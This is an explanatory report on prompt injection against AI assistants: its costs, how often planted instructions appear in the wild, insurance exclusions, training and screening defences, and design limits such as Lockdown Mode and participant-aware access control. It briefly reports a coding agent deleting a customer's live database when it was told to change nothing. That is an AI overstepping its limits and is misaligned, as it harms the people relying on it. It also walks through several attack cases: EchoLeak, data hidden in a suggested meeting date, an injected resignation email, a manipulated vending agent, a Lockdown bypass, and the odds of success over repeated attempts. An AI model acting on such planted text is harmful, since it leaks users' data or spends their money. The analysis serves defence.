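Meta counted the people affected by the Instagram takeovers, but nobody has published how much money they lost. Financial losses from most other failures of AI assistants are also unpublished. Researchers have counted planted instructions, and IBM has surveyed companies about data breaches, but neither gives a total for the damage.

A single failure can hurt a company in several ways. Suppose Maria's company pays a forged invoice through her assistant. It loses the money, then has to pay someone to investigate and repair the settings. It may start requiring a second person to approve every payment, which slows everyone's work. It may also disconnect the assistant from email and lose the time the assistant had been saving.

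| Kind of cost | Example | What researchers or companies have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to victims | Stolen Instagram usernames | Numbers of accounts, but rarely money |
| Investigation and repair | Vercel's breach, which took about six months to close | Average costs of data breaches in general |
| Precautions that slow work | Approval prompts | How people respond to prompts, but not what their time costs |
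| Benefits forgone | Cline's removal of its issue sorter | How many people say they would refuse an agent access |

Precautions can take a lot of employees' time even if no attack happens. In the earlier invented example, Maria spent 10 minutes a day reading approval prompts, or about 37 hours over a year of 220 working days. For a company with 50 such employees, the total would be more than 1,800 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time job.

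The benefits people miss by not using these assistants are even harder to estimate. Most of the software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions would never give an agent access to their email, and some of them are probably right to refuse. Refusing leaves them worse off only to the extent that the convenience they lose exceeds the harm they avoid.

### How common are planted instructions?

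In April 2026 Google published the findings of a search of the public web for prompt injection. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection.

The real attempts Google found included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, self-promotion and efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and Google considered these crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a web slowly filling with traps for AI agents, but that description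 is hard to judge without the counts.

Other researchers have published counts of prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covers about half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus results from two other search services. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examines the technical information that a website sends with each page and that browsers don't display. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search for hidden text on GitHub. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies CVs supplied by the recruitment company hireEZ, which employs one of the researchers.

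| Survey | Sample | Found | Most serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus the two other services | 15,387 planted instructions | 157 harmful commands and 13 attempts to steal data |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million web responses from September 2026 | 30 sites with planted instructions | At most 8 sites, since 22 sent pranks |
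| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 | 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI | 43 attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 CVs | Hidden text in about 1% | Explicit instructions in under a tenth of those |

Most of the text that people write for AI systems is not an attempt to steal. More than half of the web instructions were meant to disrupt the AI's output, for example with requests for random numbers. About two-thirds of the hidden texts on GitHub were notes for the projects' own agents. Over 90% of the hidden texts in CVs only added content, such as lists of skills, which can mislead a screening program without instructing it.

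Few of the attempts worked when researchers tested them. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the web instructions, presenting each page in four ways. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Following the instructions often did little harm, since some only asked for a change of language or style. But the models could only write summaries, so the test can't show what an agent with access to email or payments would have done.

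Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out about eight of them (19%), and no attack succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. In a smaller test by Andrews, Claude models ignored instructions in headers by default, but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions.

These surveys probably miss the attacks that matter most to office workers. They cover public pages, GitHub and CVs, but an attack like EchoLeak would arrive in a private mailbox. A search for typical phrases would also miss an email worded like an ordinary business request. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that the site hides from readers. The attack on Cline put its instructions in a visible title, so their method would not have found one of the best-documented real attacks on an assistant.

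The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the damage. A prank on thousands of pages may hurt nobody, while one issue title probably led to the unauthorised release of Cline. More than half of the 43 GitHub attacks targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied their targets.

Criminals seem to be taking an interest in attacking AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack. These findings are evidence of attempts and preparation, but they don't show that any agent has paid.

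### What IBM's breach figures cover

The best-known cost figures come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study, conducted with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before.

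The study separates attacks that used AI from attacks on AI. Criminals used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, and those breaches cost about $6 million on average, according to a press release by IBM (2026). Most of them involved faked voices or images of real people, or malware made with AI. A fraudster can phone Maria's accounts department with a cloned voice even if the company has no AI assistant.

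About one in five organisations had a breach of their own AI models or applications. In this group, prompt injection attacks cost an average of $5.89 million, and attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data cost $6.07 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

The $5.89 million figure covers attacks on any AI application, including public chatbots and models that companies built for themselves, so it doesn't measure the cost of misled assistants alone. Many of the breaches also had familiar causes, including compromised connections to other services and badly configured cloud systems. IBM doesn't say in its article how many involved prompt injection. One-fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations, and only some of them can have had that kind of attack.

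With so few cases, one very expensive breach can dominate the average. For example (with invented numbers), nine breaches that cost $2 million each and one that cost $40.9 million also average

(9 × 2 + 40.9) ÷ 10 = $5.89 million.

The figure also doesn't isolate the cost that prompt injection added. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that some attacks on AI tools cost businesses "much more" than the average breach. But companies that run their own AI applications may be larger than others, or more often American, so their breaches might have been expensive anyway. The average US breach cost $11.5 million.

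Nor can a company use the figure alone to decide how much to spend on protection. For that it needs

expected loss = chance of a breach × cost of a breach,

and a study of organisations that have all had breaches can't supply the chance.

IBM has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells data-security products and links to them in its article about the study. SecureWorld says security teams use the report to justify their next budget. IBM also says that AI and automation saved organisations an average of $1.93 million per breach, but organisations that use such tools may be better prepared in other ways too. The study is still useful for showing what breaches cost in general. Detection, escalation and lost business made up 63% of the average cost, or about $3.1 million, so a company can face a large bill even if it fixes the flaw quickly.

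### Which incidents become public

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of AI agents that caused harm or served an attacker's purpose between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 199 incidents that met its criteria, 89 were demonstrations by researchers and 72 caused real harm. Only 2 of those 72 involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database when it was supposed to change nothing.

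On this evidence, ordinary mistakes by agents have caused far more known harm than planted instructions. But a mistake like Replit's, in which a customer's data disappeared, is much easier to notice than the copying of a price list, which leaves the original in place. The true gap between accidents and attacks is therefore probably smaller than 62 to 2.

Security companies have good reason to publish demonstrations, which show their skill and advertise their products, while victims have reason to keep quiet. In many places the law requires a company to report stolen personal data, which is why Meta gave Maine the exact number of people affected. A furniture maker that lost its price ceiling would usually have no such duty and might prefer that its suppliers never found out.

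When a maker fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and may never learn that they were exposed. They may also lack the records to check for past misuse, as with ReLeak's file attack. Outsiders then have to rely on the maker to search for victims and publish what it finds.

The count also depends on how an incident is defined. Wang and colleagues include an incident only if an agent took an action through a tool. That would exclude the token theft behind the Vercel breach, because the attacker used the tokens directly. IBM lists compromised connections among the causes of AI-related breaches, so its study might include a similar theft.

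Some reports blame AI unfairly. Wang and colleagues corrected errors in 76 of the 253 records they first collected, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. Two other records conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

### Who pays for a forged invoice?

If Maria's assistant pays a fraudster, her employer bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. The fraudster ought to pay but is usually hard to find. Courts can act when they know who planted the instructions. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes a US case in which a plaintiff faced sanctions for hiding instructions in a court filing.

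The assistant's maker is easier to find, but business software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes, often to about a year's fees. Suppose the furniture maker pays $30 a month for each of 50 employees. A limit of one year's fees would be

30 × 12 × 50 = $18,000,

which would not cover a forged invoice for $60,000. The company would also have to show that the maker was at fault. The maker could point out that Maria approved the payment, and she could reply that the prompt left out the account number.

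The bank or payment site received a valid order from a signed-in customer, so it can argue that it did what it was told. Maria would probably not have to repay the money, though she might have to answer to her manager. People who use an assistant or online account privately, like some of the Instagram victims, have no employer to cover the loss.

Insurance may cover some of the employer's loss, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so policyholders could argue that they were covered. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the way insurers came to treat cyber risk.

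Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists three of these forms:

| Form | Harm arising from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

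Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", which clearly includes Maria's assistant. But general liability insurance mainly covers injury or damage to other people, so it probably wouldn't pay for a forged invoice even without the exclusion. The exclusion might matter more if her assistant published a customer's private details.

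Some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions, which the law firm Lathrop GPM describes as removing cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved. The insurer Berkley introduced one for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. It also excludes a policyholder's failure to recognise content that someone else produced with AI. If the furniture maker's investors sued its directors for connecting an assistant to the payment system without proper controls, an exclusion like this could leave the directors without cover.

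A cyber or crime policy is more likely to cover the invoice. Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026) reports that some cyber insurers cap payouts for AI losses at about a tenth of the policy's total limit, while others offer explicit cover and base the price on how well the customer manages its AI. Kovrr sells services for measuring such risks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Under a $500,000 policy with such a cap, the company could recover at most $50,000 of its $60,000 loss.

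In July, an ISO specialist who helped write the exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that no leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret the exclusions. AI lawsuits have multiplied, but most are about issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they offer little guidance on cases where an assistant was misled.

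A court would have to decide when a loss "arises out of" AI. Maria's assistant repeated a fraudster's email accurately, and she might have paid the same invoice if she had read the email herself. The insurer could argue that the assistant prepared the payment, and the company could argue that this was ordinary invoice fraud. It would help the company to get a written answer from its insurer before renewing the policy.

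## How well do training and filters stop planted instructions?

A company would have fewer losses if its assistant ignored the instructions that outsiders plant in emails, web pages and files. Developers mainly try to achieve this by training the model to ignore such instructions, marking outside text so the model can recognise it, and using a second program to screen the text first. The best models now resist nearly all the attacks in their developers' own tests, but an attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed than those scores suggest.

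### Training, marking and screening

To train a model against prompt injection, a developer gives it tasks whose material contains planted instructions and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying them. People can't write attacks fast enough to supply the many varied examples that training needs. OpenAI therefore built an attacking model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), and trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red could control text such as the body of an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. It earned a reward when a defender followed its instructions, and a defender earned one when it resisted them and completed the original task. If defenders hadn't needed to complete the task, they could have scored perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its main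 family of models in summer 2026.

This training may not protect against an attack unlike any that GPT-Red tried. It also can't give the model a simple rule to follow, because Maria wants an invoice to influence the payment but not which files her assistant opens. The model has to infer what she would accept, and it can get this wrong.

Marking helps the model identify text from outsiders. The software can put markers before and after the text or alter it throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual symbol. The developer then tells the model to treat anything marked as information only. Marking fails if the developer overlooks a source, as Microsoft did with pull request descriptions in Azure DevOps. It can also fail when an outsider's text arrives in a trusted file, such as a colleague's report into which Copilot has copied hidden instructions. Even if every mark is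 correct, the model can still follow instructions in the marked text.

A classifier can block crude attacks before the assistant sees them, but the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes another attack email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, and it worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the classifier often lacks the context to do it. For example, a classifier that sees only the email can't tell whether the recipient had actually discussed a restructuring.

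Developers usually combine these defences. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends hardening the model, checking its inputs and outputs, and adding limits in the surrounding system. If training and a classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. In practice the failures are likely to be related, because an email that reads like ordinary business is hard for both to detect.

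### What the system cards report

AI companies publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two tests that used known attacks. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, resisted all the attacks, which arrived through connectors, to the precision OpenAI reports. In the second, it resisted 91% of the attacks, which arrived through search and function calls (a function call is a model's request for software to do something). OpenAI says the attacks in the second test were stronger, so the gap may have little to do with the route.

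In August, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red. Sol followed 0.05% of the direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% of the indirect ones, in which the instructions come from outside content. The relevant attacks for an assistant that reads Maria's mail are the indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that these figures come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach at a real company.

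GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did much better. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row instead shows the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at the same scenario.

| Test | Attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Fixed set of known attacks | 0.0% | Test retired |
| Search and function calls | Fixed set of stronger attacks | 9.0% | Test retired |
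| GPT-Red, indirect | Written by GPT-Red, which revises its attacks as it goes | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company retired the first two tests because recent models had become too good at them. The Gray Swan test is the most useful of the four for judging progress, because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, chose them from competitions it had held earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tool use, and tried to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

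The success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell about 18-fold between the two models, while the Gray Swan figure fell about threefold. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains only a little of this difference. A more likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red's kind of attack. A threefold improvement in two months is still impressive.

OpenAI's dots ran on GPT-6 Astra when they launched, but a cheaper assistant may use a weaker model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. That means about 14 times as many attacks got through as with Astra. A company that chooses a cheaper model may be giving up much of Astra's protection without realising it.

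In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. That was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Both companies have since replaced these models, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model isn't always harder to fool. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Jailbreaks come from the user rather than planted text, so resistance to prompt injection may not have fallen too, but GPT-6 Astra's scores don't necessarily apply to its successor.

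### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

A model can get a perfect score on a fixed test and still be easy to attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in OpenAI's connector test, yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. The connector test contained known attacks that developers had had time to train against, while GPT-Red could look for attacks that still worked.

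An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds and revises the attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tested its attacks on a simulated copy of OpenAI's browser agent. After each attempt, it received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which real attackers wouldn't normally see. In one demonstration, it placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks like this one.

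The attacker's skill also matters a great deal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition, run by Gray Swan, in which people tried to plant instructions that AI agents would follow. The co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's test environment and compared human attackers with GPT-Red, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. The human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. A developer that had tested GPT-5.1 only with the human attackers would have thought it far safer than it was.

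OpenAI made that comparison itself, but an outside test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used four families of automated attack, 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all the fixed ones, which disguised a harmful request in a set way. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted. The test covered jailbreaks, so the exact rates wouldn't apply to planted instructions, but retrying gives an attacker the same kind of advantage in both.

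A new setting can also expose a weakness. In another test in the GPT-6 Astra card, an agent working on a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but a real attacker would also keep revising an attack until it worked.

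### Two hundred attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with Meta's support assistant. The next table applies this formula to OpenAI's results for indirect attacks.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 44% | more than 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 35% | 99.7% |
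| 1% (invented) | 14% | 87% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 3% | 34% |

Better training clearly helps, since 34% is much lower than near certainty. But few companies would accept a one-in-three chance of losing their files to a persistent attacker. To keep the chance below 1% over 200 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 20,000, roughly 40 times lower than GPT-6 Astra's. To be 95% confident of such a low rate, a tester would need about 60,000 independent attempts without a single success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

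Real attempts are not independent, however. According to VentureBeat's report on a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attack on the model succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the attack had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have passed 94% after only 15. Adding safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

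The gap probably exists because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all tasks and no chance on the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 200 attempts per task the attacker has succeeded on only about 49% of tasks, compared with 87% if every task had a 1% chance. If a hundred attempts on one task fail, it is probably one of the hard ones, and another hundred won't achieve much.

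An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed on later ones. If the chance of success is 1% on each of the first 100 attempts and 3% on each of the next 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 98%.

Detection can help the defender more than either of these effects. If the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good, an attacker who keeps trying gets in before being caught with probability

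p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the company catches 5% of failed attempts (d), the attacker has at most about a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught, however many attempts they planned. Catching even one failure in 20 greatly reduces the value of retrying. But the company then has to keep the attacker out, which is hard when new email addresses are free.

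An attacker can also avoid detection by practising elsewhere. OpenAI demonstrated this with Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red refined an attack on a simulated copy of Vendy and then used it on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered another item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal could similarly buy a subscription to the assistant that Maria's company uses and test emails on their own mailbox, so that her company would see only the final version.

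The sums also change if the attacker doesn't care whom they rob. Sending one email to 10,000 companies, with a 0.21% chance at each, gives an average of

10,000 × 0.0021 = 21 successes.

That average holds whether or not the assistants fail independently. But if all the companies use the same model, their assistants will tend to fail on the same emails. Most emails with planted instructions might then work at none of the companies, while an occasional one could work at hundreds before anyone notices.

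### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to social engineering, the scams and manipulation that people face. It wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In March 2026 it compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers' lies to succeed, so it trains the worker and also limits the refunds. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) similarly describes the problem as one that Google has to keep working on.

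The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has doubts about training and filters because models lack separate channels for instructions and data. Better training can make a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but it doesn't separate the two.

The most hopeful view is that more capable models will make successful attacks rare. OpenAI, which also holds a version of this view, expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though it says such a model won't always be practical or affordable to use. It also sees GPT-Red as the start of a cycle in which current models help make future ones safer. The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% in OpenAI's own tests supports this, and the company says training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red didn't make the model less capable at ordinary work.

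Intelligence alone doesn't explain the improvement, though. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smallest model, Luna, was slightly better at resisting indirect attacks than the largest, Sol. Attackers also benefit from better models. OpenAI built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, from its most capable models partly so that it would improve along with them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but criminals can use other models, and a company whose assistant runs on an older model may face attacks written with a newer one.

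These positions conflict less than they seem to, because hardly anyone promises a model that can never be fooled. They differ mainly on how rare successful attacks can become, and on whether making them rare is enough. The comparison with people is useful here, but it makes assistants look safer than they are. A fraudster can practise on an exact copy of an assistant, which is impossible with Maria. A trick that fools one assistant is also more likely to work on others than a trick that fools Maria is to work on the next buyer.

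For an office like Maria's, training may soon be enough to stop most casual attacks, such as instructions left on a web page for any assistant that reads it. A skilled attacker probably wouldn't spend weeks trying to learn the maximum price a furniture maker will pay for oak. A bank's payment system is worth that effort, and attacks on even GPT-6 Astra would succeed too often for the bank to rely on training alone.

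## Which designs limit the damage, and what do they cost users?

A bank that can't count on its assistant to resist every planted instruction can still limit the damage when it obeys one, by putting fixed rules in the ordinary software around the model. Engineers call these rules deterministic because they give the same answer to the same request whatever the model has read, so an attacker can't get an exception by planting text. An ownership check, which Meta's recovery tool lacked, is one such rule.

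Users lose the most functionality under the simplest rules. Removing any one of Willison's three conditions for data theft would protect Maria's price ceiling, but it would also stop her assistant from doing part of its job. So designers have looked for rules that forbid less but still guarantee some protection.

### Lockdown Mode closes the exits

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off many of the features through which data could leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that most users don't need the setting, which the company built for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI first offered it on Enterprise and similar plans, and began offering it to personal accounts and small businesses on 4 June.

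When an AI assistant opens a live web page, the address it requests can carry stolen text to the page's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT therefore reads only stored copies of pages. A planted instruction may still cause the model to try to visit an attacker's address, but no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server doesn't receive it.

Lockdown Mode limits or disables many ChatGPT features. Search results may be old or missing, and answers may not show images. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though the user can still upload them. Agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, don't work. On personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections, which rules out shopping agents and the Finances feature.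 Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that Lockdown Mode can't run alongside Developer Mode.

Lockdown Mode is less strict for large companies. It doesn't automatically turn off their connectors, because some of their work depends on them, so an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to keep. OpenAI advises against allowing any write action whose result an outsider might see, which would include an email to a supplier. Following this advice would stop Maria's assistant from writing to suppliers, but if her administrator makes an exception, data could still leak through those emails.

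Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because it doesn't rely on an AI model to judge what is safe. Of his three conditions, he thinks ways to send data out are the easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful. He also pointed out that the need for such a setting implies that ChatGPT, as most people use it, can't reliably stop a determined thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that losing some features was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

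Even with the setting on, planted instructions still reach the model through uploaded files and stored pages and can distort its answers. The setting doesn't cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A user with a personal account can also turn it off for a single chat, and someone in a hurry may do so for a chat that contains a risky document.

In November, researchers used HTML pop-ups to get around OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, which reports that OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Brinsa's *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (2026) links the finding to the security company Check Point and says that the data left through a convenience feature that wasn't on OpenAI's list of restrictions. This was a demonstration, but it shows a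 weakness of any design that lists the features to turn off, because data can still leave through a feature missing from the list. A design that blocked every outside connection except a short list of approved ones would fail less often, but it would also break more features.

### Has this address appeared in public before?

When Lockdown Mode is off, ChatGPT can open live pages, so OpenAI checks their addresses. To steal text through a web address, an attacker usually has to make the assistant write a new address containing that text. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the check, which looks for such new addresses.

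OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, it checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, someone published the address independently of the conversation, and ChatGPT can load it. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

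Checking the whole address is safer than trusting certain sites, because a trusted site may forward a request somewhere else. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved sites in a similar way, through a Teams service that would fetch any address. A check like OpenAI's, which looks for the exact address in a crawler's records, would probably have stopped it, because no crawler could have recorded an address that Copilot had only just written. Short lists of trusted sites also cause frequent warnings on ordinary pages, and OpenAI worries that people would learn to click through the warnings.

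An attacker can still leak a little through addresses that are already public. If the assistant can choose among N indexed pages on an attacker's site, the choice itself reveals up to

log₂ N bits

of information. With 1,000 pages, that is about 10 bits, enough for a three-digit number such as Maria's price ceiling. A contract of 20,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take about 16,000 visits. The check therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets.

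*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, says that OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak. The post suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address more than once in a session, which would slow the leak but not stop it. In early 2023, the researcher told OpenAI about the original problem, the automatic loading of addresses that contain private data. OpenAI added its first protection that December, but some of its apps went without it, so the new check's effectiveness also depends on whether every product team uses it.

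Small differences in the rules for which links an assistant may follow can matter. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages could follow links it found on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) described how researchers used this in an attack to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the problem by removing the ability to follow those links, which an honest user might have wanted.

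### Who else will read the reply?

Blocking data leaks through the web doesn't stop data from leaving in a message the user wants to send to the attacker. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and asks her to name a day. Hidden text in the email tells her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the email, and Bob learns the figure.

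An output filter would have to guess that a date stood for an amount of money. A filter on Bob's email might do no better, because Alice's manager could legitimately ask her for the same figure. Whether to block the request depends on whether the person asking is allowed to know the figure.

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, therefore propose participant-aware access control. Before the model reads a file, the software checks that everyone in the exchange may open it:

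usable files = (files Alice can open) ∩ (files Bob can open)

One design lets the assistant use only documents that everyone in the conversation can open. Suppose Bob asks Alice's assistant about a revenue report that Alice can open but he can't. The report never reaches the model, so no instructions from Bob can make the model reveal the report's figures, even in hidden form. If Alice's manager asks instead, the assistant can use the report because both of them can open it. Adding recipients can only reduce the set of usable documents, because each new recipient, such as Charlie if Bob copies him, must have access too.

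In the purchasing example, the check for shared assistants compared the employee's permissions with the assistant's. This rule also checks the permissions of the people who will receive the result. It works best among colleagues, because the company already records their permissions.

Maria's supplier has no account on her company's file store, so the rule, applied literally, leaves the assistant with none of the company's files, not even the contract both sides signed. The software would need another record of what Maria has already shared with the supplier, such as their earlier emails and attachments.

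Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when Alice reviews the draft herself, since she can explicitly agree to use restricted material. In Bob's case, a request to use the revenue report to choose a meeting date should look strange to her. But the exception brings back the approval prompt, with all its weaknesses. If the assistant sends emails without review, the software must leave out the restricted material.

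The rule also depends on accurate permissions. If someone has accidentally opened the revenue report to the whole company, Bob passes the check because he is an employee. The rule covers only people whom the software counts as participants. In EchoLeak, only the employee was supposed to see Copilot's answer, so the check would have allowed every file the employee could open, and the data would still have leaked through the image address. Stopping both attacks takes one rule about who receives an answer and another about how data can leave the system.

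Microsoft uses a related rule in Copilot Tuning, a service that trains models on a company's own documents. A person can use the resulting model only if they are allowed to read every document used to train it. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how much less useful an email assistant becomes under their rule.

### A plan made before anyone reads the email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what outsiders' text can make an assistant do. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models, one that can act but never reads outsiders' text and one that reads the text but can't act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

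1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. It doesn't see any emails or files.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the tools.
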